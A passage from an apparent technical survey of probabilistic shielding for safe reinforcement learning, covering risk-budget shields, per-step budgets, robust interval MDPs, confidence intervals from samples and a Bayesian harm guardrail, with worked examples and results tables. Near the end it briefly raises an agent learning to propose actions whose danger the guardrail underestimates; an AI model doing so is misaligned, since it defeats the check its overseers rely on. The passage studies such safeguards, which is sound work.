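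| Model | States | Decisions per second: classical | offline | online | Extra memory in MB: offline | online | memoryless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| corridor | 15 | 2,700 | 2,100 | 1,800 | 40 | 72 | 42 |
| power management | 797 | 2,900 | 2,300 | 1,600 | 391 | 362 | 27 |
| smaller drone grid | 1,859 | 2,700 | 1,600 | 700 | 229 | 432 | 194 |
| larger drone grid | about 87,000 | 2,200 | 1,800 | 900 | 126 | 99 | 117 |

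A shield's memory use depends more on how varied the agent's histories are than on the size of the model, so the larger drone grid needed less memory than the smaller one. Long episodes slow the online shield. On the smaller grid, its speed fell from 2,200 decisions per second with 10-step episodes to 300 with 200-step episodes. The optimistic and pessimistic shields use only a few megabytes because they store just a running total and the current path's probability.

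Building a good shield takes a lot of data. With a threshold of 0.2, most offline shields were close to their final permissiveness after 40,000 logged steps, but the one for the greedy agent on the smaller drone grid was still improving. Heck and colleagues call this need for data the method's main weakness. They propose, but have not yet tested, *sliding-window* shields, which use only the last few steps of the history as a compromise between full memory and none.

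Their guarantees also require the MDP's exact transition probabilities. They expect a smaller model with only the safety-relevant parts of the environment could be enough, but the guarantees wouldn't carry over without careful treatment of how the two models relate.

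## Shields that carry a risk budget

The shields in the previous section receive the history of a single run, which does not show what the agent would have done on other paths. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) have the agent supply this information. The agent carries a *risk budget*, the probability of disaster it is still allowed for the rest of the run. Each time it acts, it divides this budget among the states it might reach next.

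### Dividing the budget

Each state of the enlarged model is a pair (s, q), where s is a state of the original MDP and q is the remaining budget. A run starts at (s0, ν), so the initial budget is the safety threshold. In (s, q), the agent chooses a probability d(a) for each action a and a budget α(s′) for each possible next state s′. Its choice must satisfy two conditions:

- Σ_a d(a) · Σ_s′ P(s, a, s′) · α(s′) ≤ q
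- α(s′) ≥ V_min(s′) for every s′.

The first condition keeps the expected next budget at or below the current one, so one next state may receive more than q as long as others receive less. The second condition stops the agent from declaring a risk lower than any policy could achieve. Since V_min is 1 in a bad state, every bad state must get a budget of 1. A probability r of moving directly into a bad state therefore uses up r of the current budget. When the run moves to s′, it continues from (s′, α(s′)).

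The agent always has at least one permitted choice, because it can take the safest action and assign each next state its minimum risk. The average of these risks is V_min(s), which is at most q. By contrast, the memoryless shield of Brorholt and colleagues can leave an agent in a state with no allowed action.

### Why the budget bounds the risk

Let W_n(s, q) be the highest probability of reaching a bad state from (s, q) within n steps, over all policies that meet the two conditions. We show by induction that W_n(s, q) ≤ q for every n.

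For n = 0, the probability is 1 in bad states, where the budget is also 1, and 0 everywhere else. Now suppose that the claim holds for n. In any state that is not bad,

W_{n+1}(s, q) = sup_{d, α} Σ_a d(a) · Σ_s′ P(s, a, s′) · W_n(s′, α(s′))

≤ sup_{d, α} Σ_a d(a) · Σ_s′ P(s, a, s′) · α(s′) ≤ q.

The first inequality uses the claim for n, and the second is the budget condition. Every run that reaches a bad state does so after finitely many steps, so the probability of ever reaching one is also at most q. At the start, q = ν, so every compliant policy is safe.

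Hamel-De le Court and colleagues state this theorem for policies that depend only on s and q, but the induction also covers policies that use the whole history. Like the certificate u from the discussion of upper bounds, the budget attaches a number to each state, and no permitted choice can raise its average.

### The two examples with budgets

In the two-step example, the agent starts with a budget of 0.2. If it takes the risky action, it enters the bad state with probability 0.1 and the second state with probability 0.9. This leaves a budget of at most (0.2 − 0.1)/0.9, or about 0.111, for the second state. After a careful action, the full 0.2 remains. The last step needs a budget of at least 0.1.

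| First action | Budget in the second state | Second action | Budget for the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| careful | 0.2 | careful | 0.2 |
| careful | 0.2 | risky | 0.111 |
| risky | 0.111 | careful | 0.111 |
| risky | 0.111 | risky | 0.012 (too low) |

The three safe deterministic policies comply, and the unsafe one does not. An agent that has taken the first risk may still take the second with probability up to about 0.123, the value at which its total risk reaches exactly 0.2.

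In the two-branch example, the agent starts with a risk budget of 0.5 and moves left or right with equal probability. It assigns a budget of L to the left branch and R to the right, subject to (L + R)/2 ≤ 0.5. It can choose (1, 0), which allows the risky action on the left and forbids it on the right, or (0, 1), which does the opposite. With (0.5, 0.5), it may take the risky action with probability up to 0.5 on either side.

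These limits are the same as in the saturated shields for this example, but the agent chooses how to divide the allowance, whereas the designer of a saturated shield has to fix the division. The agent must choose before the run goes left or right. This timing keeps the system safe, because an agent that could wait for the first move would claim the full allowance on whichever side it reached.

### What the agent declares in advance

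Heck and colleagues proved that a shield that uses only the history and the current choice cannot always both be safe and leave every safe policy alone. Comparing the definitions shows why budgets avoid this obstacle. Heck and colleagues do not make this comparison, and they mention the budget method only in passing, among methods for training agents.

Their proof relies on a safe policy and an unsafe one that behave identically on the left branch. With budgets, the two policies already differ at the start, because the safe one can declare (1, 0) while the unsafe one takes both risks and would need to declare (1, 1). The average of (1, 1) is 1, which exceeds the budget of 0.5.

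The disadvantage is that the agent has to produce these declarations. An operator who wants to shield an existing agent that outputs only actions could add a fixed rule for dividing the budget. But the combined shield would again depend only on the history and the choice, so the impossibility theorem would apply to it. For instance, a rule that always divides the budget equally would override the safe policy that takes the risk only on the left.

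Even with declarations, the shield does not accept every safe policy unchanged. Suppose an agent in the two-step example tosses a fair coin in the first state to decide whether to take the first risk, and takes the second only if it took the first. Its total risk is about 0.186. Both first actions lead to the same second state, and α gives that state a single budget. This budget would have to be 0.19 to allow the second risk, so the coin toss would need a budget of 0.05 + 0.95 · 0.19 = 0.2305 at the start. However, the agent can still toss the coin and then take the second risk with probability 0.474, whatever the coin showed. This policy complies, has the same total risk and visits each state as often as the original, so it also earns the same expected reward when rewards depend on the state.

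### Safety and near-optimality

A program usually computes V_min only approximately, and an estimate that is too low could break the guarantee. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore replace V_min with an upper bound β that is at most ε too high in any state. They also require that

min_a Σ_s′ P(s, a, s′) · β(s′) ≤ β(s)

in every state that is not bad, which ensures that the agent never runs out of permitted choices. Interval iteration and the other sound methods provide such a bound.

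The safety theorem holds for any β of this kind with β(s0) ≤ ν. Three further results concern the reward:

- For every such β, some deterministic policy that depends only on s and q earns the highest reward possible behind the shield.
- If β equals V_min, this reward is the highest that any safe policy of the original MDP can earn, even one that uses its whole history.
- If some policy has a risk strictly below ν, the best reward behind the shield approaches this optimum as β approaches V_min.

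"Deterministic" here refers to the enlarged model, where a single choice can include a distribution over the original actions.

An overestimate in β never makes the shield unsafe, but it can restrict the agent's choices. Suppose that β is 0.12 instead of 0.1 in the first two states of the two-step example. Taking the first risk leaves at most 0.111 for the second state, where 0.12 is now needed, so the agent can no longer take the second risk with certainty. Without the extra assumption in the third result, the lowest achievable risk could be exactly ν, and any overestimate at the start would then make the shield impossible to construct.

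These results all assume a finite MDP with known transition probabilities, at least for the safety-relevant part of the model. Budget shields for uncertain probabilities need a stronger condition. The rewards can be unknown, and any reinforcement learning algorithm can search for a good policy behind the shield.

### Training behind the shield

A neural network that controls the agent may output a choice that exceeds the budget, so Hamel-De le Court and colleagues convert the output into a permitted choice. The network outputs a preferred action and a second one. If the preferred action fits the budget, the agent takes it. If only the second fits, the agent chooses randomly between the two, giving the preferred action as much probability as the budget allows. If neither fits, the agent uses a weighted average of permitted distributions over actions. In the second state of the two-step example,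 if the preferred action is the risky one and the second is the careful one, a budget of 0.111 lets the agent take the risky action with probability 0.123.

The experiments tested the method on small control problems. In media streaming, the agent fills a data buffer and must not use the fast setting in more than half of its steps. In the grid tasks, it must avoid bombs or lava even though its moves sometimes do not go as intended. In *Pac-Man*, it must avoid a ghost.

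| Task | States | Steps per run | Threshold | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| media streaming | 462 | 40 | 0.001 | 25,000 |
| bombs | 81 | 100 | 0.05 | 25,000 |
| bombs with changing goals | 900 | 250 | 0.05 | 100,000 |
| lava (two maps) | 400 | 600 | 0.01 | 200,000 |
| *Pac-Man* | over 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 500,000 |

The shielded agent stayed within the threshold throughout training in every task, and in the bomb and lava tasks its reward reached or nearly reached the maximum of 1. It usually learned slightly more slowly than an unshielded agent, but much more slowly in the lava tasks, where the unshielded agent headed straight for the goal and the shielded one had to find a safer route.

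CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, two standard algorithms that learn to respect a constraint, earned significantly less reward in all the tasks. Strict thresholds seemed to be part of the problem, so Hamel-De le Court and colleagues repeated the comparison with a threshold of 0.5. CPO then found roughly the best policy in media streaming and the simpler bomb task, though much more slowly than the shielded agent. PPO-Lagrangian did not converge in either. In the lava tasks and the harder bomb task, neither algorithm converged within a million steps.

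### Learning without a model

*ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) applies risk budgets when the transition probabilities are unknown. It measures safety by the expected cost the agent incurs from events such as touching an obstacle. A neural network, the *critic*, learns an estimate Q(s, a) of the lowest expected future cost the agent can achieve after taking action a in state s.

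The agent assigns a budget to each action, and the shield raises any budget that is below the critic's estimate. If the average budget over the agent's actions then exceeds the current budget, the shield mixes in the action with the lowest estimated risk until the average fits. If even that action's estimated risk exceeds the current budget, the shield selects it anyway.

After the agent takes action a with budget y and arrives in s′, its new budget is

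y − Q(s, a) + Q(s′),

where Q(s′) is the estimated lowest cost from s′. Every possible next state thus receives its own estimated minimum plus the same surplus. Unlike in the original construction, the agent cannot move budget from one possible outcome to another. Leaving out discounting, this rule always yields (0.5, 0.5) in the two-branch example. If the risky action earned a reward of 2 on the left and 1 on the right, the best policy behind this shield would earn 0.5 · (1 + 0.5) = 0.75 on average, while the division (1, 0) would earn 1. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues accordingly prove optimality only for deterministic environments, where each action has a single outcome. They suggest that an agent could learn how to distribute the budget in other environments.

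The safety guarantee depends on the critic's accuracy. If its largest error is Δ, and costs one step later count γ times as much, the proof bounds the expected discounted cost by

x₀/γ + 2Δ/(1 − γ),

where x₀ is the initial budget. The experiments used γ = 0.995, so the second term is 400Δ. An error of just 0.01 would add 4 to the bound, when the cost limits were only 5 or 10. Random exploration during training adds another term. If costs are at most 1 per step and the agent acts at random in one step out of a thousand, that term is already about 33.

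A limit on discounted cost is also weaker than a limit on the probability of disaster. With a discount factor of γ = 0.995, an accident after 200 steps counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

In tests on six simulated robot tasks, with three random seeds each, ProSh did better than these bounds suggest. It stayed below the cost limit throughout training in two running tasks, and after a short initial period in two tasks where the robot had to circle an area. In the two tasks with obstacles between the robot and its goal, ProSh's average cost was mostly below the limit, but some runs exceeded it. PPO-Saute, the only alternative that was safe in those two tasks, earned almost no reward.

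### Requirements about future risk

A plain threshold allows an agent to enter very dangerous situations as long as it does so rarely. *SC2* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2026) extends risk budgets to *nested* requirements, which limit the probability of entering such situations. In the paper's example, the agent must, with probability at least 0.9, never enter a state from which its own policy has less than a 0.6 chance of staying safe forever. An operator might want a person to take over in such a state.

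This requirement is stricter than limiting the overall risk to 0.1. A run that reaches a bad state has no chance of staying safe, so the requirement already limits the probability of reaching one to 0.1. But if 15% of runs enter a state with a 50% chance of disaster and all other runs are safe, the overall risk is 0.075, and the policy still fails because too many runs enter that state.

SC2 replaces the single budget with a list of declarations. For each part of the requirement that concerns a probability, the agent declares a minimum that the true probability must reach. For each part that is either true or false in a state, the list records whether the agent claims it holds. The declared probabilities must agree with the average of those for the next states, much as budgets must. A declaration can depend on the action that led to the next state, so the coin-tossing policy from the two-step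 example could pass unchanged.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy behind this shield meets the requirement, including during training, and that the best of these policies earns as much reward as any policy that meets it. They again assume a known model. The program must also find which combinations of declarations some policy can fulfil in each state. Their tests used media streaming, a bomb task and two versions of *Pac-Man*, the larger with over 100,000 states. They set the outer probability to 0.5 or 0.9.

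### A separate budget for each step

Goodall and Belardinelli use a simpler scheme in RECREG. The designer divides the threshold into budgets ε_0, ε_1, ε_2, … that sum to at most ν. At step t, the shield allows an action if the total risk of taking it and then following a *backup policy* is below ε_t. Otherwise the backup policy, which is designed to be as safe as possible, chooses the action.

The argument for safety uses a *union bound*, the fact that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. If the last action the agent chose for itself before a disaster was at step t, only the backup policy acted afterwards, so disasters of this kind have a probability of at most ε_t. Summing over all steps, the total probability of disaster is at most ν.

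This sum leaves out disasters that happen before the agent has chosen any action for itself. The published theorem requires the backup policy's risk from the start to be below the threshold, but that risk can add to the sum. Suppose that ν is 0.2, a run has two steps and each step has a budget of 0.1. The only first action leads to state A or state B with equal probability. In B, disaster follows with probability 0.38 whatever the agent does. In A, the agent can stay safe or take an action with a risk of 0.09. The backup policy's risk is 0.19, so the theorem's conditions hold. But the shield allows the risky action in A, which raises the total risk to 0.5 · 0.38 + 0.5 · 0.09 = 0.235. Requiring the backup policy's risk plus the sum of the step budgets to be at most ν prevents this. A shield that divides one budget among next states also prevents it, since B must receive 0.38, which leaves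 only 0.02 for A.

Separate step budgets can also be very conservative. Dividing a threshold of 0.2 equally over 100 steps leaves 0.002 per step. For runs of unlimited length, Goodall and Belardinelli suggest budgets that shrink with the square of the step number, which gives the first step about 61% of the total and the tenth about 0.6%. The test also counts unavoidable future risk again at every step. In the two-step example, an equal division gives each of the three steps 0.067. This is less than the unavoidable risk of 0.1, so the shield blocks both risky actions.

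Goodall and Belardinelli say the equal division is typically too conservative and describe an alternative that carries the remaining budget forward, subtracting only each action's immediate risk and adjusting the rest because the run has survived. After the first risk in the two-step example, this leaves (0.2 − 0.1)/0.9, or 0.111, the same as before. The rule must be applied more carefully when the next states differ in minimum risk. In the example with A and B, the first action has no immediate risk, so A would get a budget of the full 0.2 instead of 0.02.

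They also compared RECREG with the budget shield of 2025, giving both methods the exact transition probabilities.

| Task (required probability of safety) | RECREG: reward | RECREG: safety | Budget shield: reward | Budget shield: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| media streaming (0.96) | −21.4 | 0.951 | −26.0 | 0.990 |
| lava (0.95) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.933 | 0.978 |
| bombs with changing goals (0.99) | 26.3 | 0.997 | 19.0 | 0.985 |
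| small *Pac-Man* (0.99) | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.966 | 0.993 |

Each method fell slightly short of the required safety in one task, but by no more than the reported margin of error. RECREG earned more reward in all four tasks, even though only the budget shield has a proof that its best policy is optimal under the overall threshold. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the budget shield's lower reward to its larger set of choices, which makes learning harder because the agent has to pick a number for every possible next state. In media streaming, the agent with the budget shield failed in about 1% of runs when the threshold allowed 4%, so it left most of its budget unused.

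## Worst cases when the transition probabilities are uncertain

Most of the guarantees so far need the exact transition probabilities. Engineers usually estimate these from tests or logs, and a small error can make an unsound rule look sound. In the two-step example, forbidding the second risky action gives a worst case of 0.19, just under the threshold of 0.2. If each risk is really 0.11 instead of 0.1, the worst case is 1 − 0.89², or about 0.208, which is over the threshold.

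### Interval and robust MDPs

An *interval MDP* gives a lower and an upper bound on each transition probability instead of an exact value. For a state s and an action a, let 𝒫(s, a) be the set of distributions over next states that respect the bounds. A *robust MDP* generalizes this by allowing any set of transition functions. Papers on these models often describe the uncertainty as a game in which an imaginary player, *nature*, picks the probabilities.

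A verifier who knows only a multi-strategy θ and the intervals has to consider every compliant policy together with every admissible choice of probabilities. In this double worst case, the agent and nature both maximise the risk, so one imaginary player can choose for both, as with the adversarial environment earlier. The value is 1 in bad states, and everywhere else

V(s) = max_{a ∈ θ(s)} max_{p ∈ 𝒫(s, a)} Σ_s′ p(s′) · V(s′).

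The correct solution is again the smallest one. *Robust value iteration* finds it by applying the equation repeatedly, and deciding when to stop requires the same care as in ordinary value iteration.

Suppose each risk of 0.1 in the two-step example could be anything from 0.05 to 0.15. The worst case is when every risk is 0.15, which gives the last column of the table.

| Risky actions allowed | Every risk 0.05 | Every risk 0.1 | Every risk 0.15 (double worst case) |
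|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| one | 0.098 | 0.19 | 0.278 |
| both | 0.143 | 0.271 | 0.386 |

At the threshold of 0.2, the verifier can now approve only the rule that forbids both risky actions. If the true risks were 0.05, the agent could safely have been allowed both.

Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes: A Place Where AI and Formal Methods Meet*, call the case in which agent and nature cooperate "optimistic" because their agent is collecting rewards. When the goal is instead to reach a disaster, the same calculation gives the pessimistic answer that a verifier wants. The cooperative case is also the easier one, since linear programming can solve it when the sets of possible transition probabilities are convex and independent of one another.

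A designer who wants the safest policy must solve a harder problem, which combines a minimum over actions with a maximum over nature's choices. Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, studies this kind of problem for discounted rewards, when linear inequalities describe the uncertainty separately for each state and action. Evaluating a fixed memoryless policy takes polynomial time, and deciding whether some policy guarantees a given reward is in NP. A polynomial-time algorithm for the second problem would also give one for parity games, and whether one exists for parity games was a long-standing open question when the paper appeared.

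### Finding nature's worst distribution

Nature cannot simply set every dangerous transition to its upper bound, because the probabilities must add up to 1. Suilen and colleagues describe a simple method based on sorting. For a verifier, it works as follows:

1. Give every next state its lower bound.
2. Sort the next states from most to least dangerous.
3. Hand out the remaining probability in that order, filling each state to its upper bound before moving on.

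Suppose a drone's next move can end in a crash, near a wall or in open air.

| Next state | Risk from there | Interval | Worst distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| crash | 1 | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.15 |
| near a wall | 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.45 |
| open air | 0.1 | 0.4 to 0.7 | 0.4 |

The lower bounds add up to 0.65, which leaves 0.35. The crash gets 0.1 of this and the wall gets the other 0.25. The worst average risk is 0.15 + 0.45 · 0.4 + 0.4 · 0.1 = 0.37. The order can change as the estimated risks change, so the program sorts again in each round.

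The worst distribution is always a corner of 𝒫(s, a), which has finitely many corners, so we can treat each pair of an allowed action and a corner as one action in an ordinary MDP. Earlier results then apply, and a deterministic memoryless policy still attains the worst case. Letting the probabilities change each time the agent returns to a state does not make the worst case any worse.

This argument assumes that nature chooses the transition probabilities separately for each state and action. If nature's choices are linked only across the actions of a single state, the verifier's answer stays the same, because the worst policy takes just one action there. A designer may get a different answer. In one of Suilen and colleagues' examples, the agent can guarantee a reward of 55 if nature sees the agent's action before choosing the probabilities, and 75 if nature must choose without seeing it.

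Links between different states do matter to the verifier, because letting nature choose separately in each state can overstate the worst case, as in the earlier example with a shared probability p.

### Permissive rules that tolerate uncertainty

In *Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs*, Huynh, Parker and Feng (2025) look for the multi-strategy that allows the most actions while ensuring that every compliant policy meets a requirement under all admissible transition probabilities. They start from the mixed-integer program for known models, which uses a binary variable to allow or forbid each action, and extend it to uncertain probabilities in two ways.

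*Vertex enumeration* uses one inequality for each corner of 𝒫(s, a). This is simple, but the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of next states.

The *dual encoding* avoids listing the corners. Let x(s′) be the bound on the risk from s′, and let low(s′) and high(s′) be the ends of its interval. The solver picks a number λ and, for each next state, two numbers u(s′) and l(s′) of at least 0, such that

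λ + u(s′) − l(s′) ≥ x(s′).

For any admissible distribution p, the average risk is then at most

Σ_s′ p(s′) · (λ + u(s′) − l(s′)) ≤ λ + Σ_s′ (high(s′) · u(s′) − low(s′) · l(s′)).

The right-hand side no longer contains p, so a single inequality covers all of nature's choices. Linear programming duality ensures that the best λ, u and l give the exact worst case. For the drone, setting λ = 0.4, u = 0.6 for the crash, l = 0.3 for open air, and every other u and l to 0 gives 0.4 + 0.15 · 0.6 − 0.4 · 0.3 = 0.37, as before. The number of variables and constraints grows only linearly with the number of transitions.

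Huynh and colleagues illustrate the effect of uncertainty with a robot that must reach its goal with probability at least 0.65. A fast action gets there directly with probability 0.78 and otherwise fails. A medium action is safer, but the robot has to use it twice. If every probability could be off by 0.1, the best multi-strategy allows only the fast action, whose worst case is 0.68. If the error is at most 0.05, or the requirement drops to 0.6, it allows both actions. Uncertainty lowers the medium action's worst case more because the error affects both steps.

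They tested both encodings on four kinds of model. The table shows the largest version of each and the share of available actions that remains in states where the agent has a choice.

| Model | States | Actions kept by a single policy | Actions kept by the multi-strategy | Vertex enumeration (seconds) | Dual encoding (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aircraft avoiding a collision | 640 | 26.2% | 99.3% | 145.4 | 4.3 |
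| partly self-driving vehicle | 567 | 33.3% | 97.5% | 2,564.7 | 4,030.2 |
| robot among obstacles | 113,036 | 24.1% | 74.1% | 3.2 | 14.8 |
| warehouse robot | 11,012 | 50.0% | 99.98% | 0.7 | 3.0 |

The dual encoding was much faster for the aircraft model, where actions have many possible outcomes. Vertex enumeration needed about 2.8 million constraints there, and the dual encoding 60,000. Vertex enumeration was faster for the other models, where each action has few outcomes. The vehicle model took over 40 minutes with either encoding despite being the smallest, so the number of states is a poor predictor of difficulty.

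### Learning the intervals from samples

The intervals often come from data. Suppose a tester tries action a in state s, and k of N trials lead to s′. The *Clopper-Pearson interval* excludes high transition probabilities that would give k or fewer arrivals in s′ a chance below τ/2, and low ones that would give k or more arrivals a chance below τ/2. It contains the true probability with confidence at least 1 − τ.

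If 10 of 100 samples end in the bad state, the 95% interval runs from 0.049 to 0.176. With 100 of 1,000 it runs from 0.082 to 0.120, and with 2,000 of 20,000 from 0.096 to 0.104.

A model has many such intervals, and the guarantee holds only if all of them are correct. By the union bound, ψ intervals that each fail with probability at most τ are all correct with probability at least 1 − ψτ. For an overall confidence of 95% with 1,000 transitions, τ has to be 0.00005. With Hoeffding's inequality, another common way to build intervals, lowering τ from 0.05 to 0.00005 makes each interval only about 70% wider.

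Verifying a requirement that a system barely meets can take a lot of data. In the two-step example, approving one risky action at a threshold of 0.2 requires an upper bound of at most about 0.1056 on each risk. If the observed frequency stays at 10%, reaching that bound with 95% overall confidence for the three unknown risks takes about 18,000 samples of each.

Samples also cannot prove that a transition is impossible, since it might just be rare. Testers can either assume they know which transitions exist or assume that every existing transition has a probability of at least p_min. In the second case, they can rule out unseen transitions once the lower bounds on the probabilities of the observed ones add up to more than 1 − p_min.

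The confidence level and the safety threshold measure different things. A shield with a threshold of 0.01 and a confidence of 95% keeps the risk at or below 0.01 unless the data were misleading, which happens with probability up to 0.05. The guarantee therefore only limits the overall probability of disaster to about 0.06.

### Budget shields for learned models

In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues extend the risk budget to robust MDPs. The agent still divides its budget among the possible next states, but the average must now fit under nature's worst distribution:

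Σ_a d(a) · max_{p ∈ 𝒫(s, a)} Σ_s′ p(s′) · α_a(s′) ≤ q.

Unlike in the earlier version, the budgets α_a can depend on the action. So when the probabilities are known, the policy in the two-step example that tosses a coin and takes the second risk only if it took the first can pass unchanged.

With risks between 0.05 and 0.15, an agent that is careful in the first state has a budget of 0.2 in the second. The last step can use 0.15 of this. A risky action would add up to 0.85 · 0.15 = 0.1275, so the agent may take it with probability at most 0.05/0.1275, or about 0.39. The best sound multi-strategy would forbid it. If the agent takes the action with this maximum probability and the true risks are 0.1, its total risk is about 0.135, which leaves about a third of the threshold unused.

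Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy behind the shield stays within the threshold for all admissible probabilities, even if these vary with the history. The shield always leaves the agent a permitted choice. They also prove that for every safe policy, some policy behind the shield earns at least as much reward, if the shield uses the exact lowest achievable risks. If it uses upper bounds instead, the loss of reward is limited. For example, if these bounds are at most 0.001 too high and the bound at the start is 0.05 below the threshold, the loss is at most about 4% of the largest possible total reward. The optimality result also requires that any simplified model the shield uses keeps enough information to identify the real history.

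If the learned intervals contain the true probabilities, safety also holds in the real environment, and the best reward approaches the optimum as the data grow. The theoretical convergence rate is less useful because, for undiscounted rewards, it depends on the expected time until a run is decided, which the general formula puts at 100 billion steps for ten states and a probability parameter of 0.1.

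Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared robust shields with ordinary budget shields built on *point estimates*, which treat observed frequencies as the true probabilities. The experiments used two versions each of media streaming, a bomb task and *Pac-Man*. The learning algorithm received between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action, with an overall confidence of 95%.

Shields built on point estimates often missed the safety threshold when the number of samples was small or moderate, though they earned high rewards. For example, if an action causes a disaster with probability 0.1, ten samples will include no disasters about 35% of the time, and the point estimate will then be 0. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the same data extends up to 0.31.

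The robust shields met the threshold in the tests but earned less reward with small samples. For a slippery version of *Pac-Man*, the smallest samples left so much uncertainty that no robust shield existed. With more data, the rewards came close to those of a shield computed from the true probabilities.

These safety measurements are rough because each evaluation used only 15 episodes, averaged over three training runs. A policy that fails in 5% of episodes has about a 46% chance of completing 15 episodes without a failure, and about a 10% chance of completing 45. A single failure in 15 episodes gives a measured failure rate of 6.7%. The repeated misses with point estimates are stronger evidence than any single miss, and the main support for the robust shields is the proof.

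### Fixed datasets

In *offline reinforcement learning*, an agent learns from existing records and cannot try anything out. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build an interval MDP from such records using Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a margin of

√(ln(2/δ) / (2N))

around an estimate from N samples, where δ is the allowed probability of error for that transition. Their shield permits an action if the agent could still keep its worst-case probability of failure below a limit θ afterwards.

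This limit applies to each action separately. It leaves out risks already taken and is calculated as if all later actions will be careful. With risks of 0.05 to 0.15 in the two-step example, a risky action followed by careful ones has a worst-case risk of 0.278. A shield with θ = 0.3 therefore allows both risky actions, and the worst case over both permitted policies and transition probabilities is 0.386. Galesloot and colleagues call a policy "θ-safe" if it uses only permitted actions, but such a policy can fail with probability greater than θ.

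The stated confidence is also not fully justified, because Hoeffding's inequality applies to observed frequencies, while the intervals are centred on estimates that also include a prior assumption. These estimates can differ noticeably from the observed frequencies when samples are few.

Nevertheless, in tests with 1,000 repetitions on four tasks, shielded algorithms generally did better than unshielded ones when there was little data, both on average and in the worst 1% of runs. In a *Pac-Man* task with about 118,000 states, the average reward in the worst 1% of shielded runs was higher than the average across all unshielded runs. These results measure reward, which includes penalties for unsafe states, so they show safety only indirectly.

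Because the limit θ was the same for every dataset, the shielded version of the original policy performed worse with more data in some tasks. More data narrowed the intervals, which lowered the worst-case risks, so the shield allowed more actions.

### Updating the shield during learning

An agent that collects its own data can improve its shield as it learns. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt and colleagues let the designer choose how the shield treats an interval. Suppose an action's risk is between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A *robust* shield uses the upper end and blocks the action, while an *optimistic* shield uses the lower end and allows it.

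Assuming the worst case can stop the agent from learning. An action with a wide interval looks dangerous, so the shield blocks it, and the agent never collects the data that would narrow the interval. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield in 5% of its steps and choose any action at random. This helps it find better routes, but the shield then cannot guarantee safety during training.

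They tested the method on five tasks, using the per-action rule of Galesloot and colleagues with a limit of 5% and a new shield every 1,000 episodes. In a task where the agent had to fly past a source of gravity, the final policy without a shield crashed in 99.2% of episodes. With the standard robust shield, it crashed in about 4%, but its average reward fell from 30.4 to 8.3.

The robust shield was not always safer. In an aircraft task, its final policies were unsafe in about 8% of episodes, above the 5% limit. The agent had found a mediocre route early and collected a lot of data about it. The probability intervals for other routes were still wide, so the shield kept the agent on the familiar one. An optimistic shield let the agent explore more routes.

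How far the shield looks ahead also matters. In another task, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one with a small risk at each of 100 steps. Shields that looked ahead 75 steps or fewer allowed the risky road, and 40.1% of episodes ended in failure. With shields that looked ahead 100 steps or more, the agent took the safe road and had no failures.

Repeated updates also weaken statistical guarantees. If a program builds ten shields and each has a 10% chance of relying on a wrong interval, the union bound on the chance of at least one error is 100%, so it provides no guarantee. A related problem arises with continuous states. In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) estimate from which states an agent can stay inside a given region for N steps with high probability. Their guarantee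 holds for a region fixed in advance, with independent data for each step of the calculation. A program that uses the same data to search for the region and keep updating the shield needs a further proof, so they present that version only as a practical template.

### Cautious but plausible hypotheses

Intervals treat every admissible probability alike, even though the data may make some far more plausible than others. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose weighting whole theories of the world by plausibility. Each theory predicts how likely a proposed action is to cause harm. Bayes' rule gives each theory a *posterior* probability, which combines its prior plausibility with how well it predicted the data.

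Averaging the predictions can hide a serious danger if the correct theory is in the minority. Taking the highest prediction of any theory would be safe but would block almost every action. Bengio and colleagues instead rank the theories from most to least probable and keep each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all those above it. Their bound is the highest harm that any remaining theory predicts.

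| Theory | Posterior probability | Predicted harm | Kept with α = 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.01 | yes |
| B | 0.3 | 0.05 | yes |
| C | 0.08 | 0.3 | yes |
| D | 0.02 | 0.9 | no |

The average prediction here is about 0.06, but the bound is 0.3. A guardrail with a limit of 0.1 would block the action if it used the bound and allow it if it used the average.

If α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the bound never falls below the true probability of harm. This is because data from the true theory rarely count heavily against it. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior, so it stays above α and the theory remains on the list. The guarantee does not require the data to be independent samples or the theories to describe an MDP.

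The true theory must be among the candidates, and a small prior makes the bound very cautious. With 1,024 equally likely theories and δ = 0.05, α must be below about 0.00005, so even very implausible theories stay on the list.

Bengio and colleagues tested this with an agent that repeatedly chooses among ten options and dies if its reward exceeds a hidden limit. With a small α, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but collected little reward. With α close to 1, the guardrail rejected few actions and the agent died often. For actions that were fatal half the time, the guardrail usually underestimated the danger when α was large.

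Like the per-action limits, the bound covers one decision at a time. To limit the risk of a whole run, a verifier would have to combine the bound with a budget or a very low limit per action.

For realistic problems, a neural network would have to estimate the posterior and search for the cautious theories. Bengio and colleagues list the network's errors as an open problem, especially if the agent learns to propose actions whose danger the network underestimates.

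## Bounding a trained neural network by a set of policies

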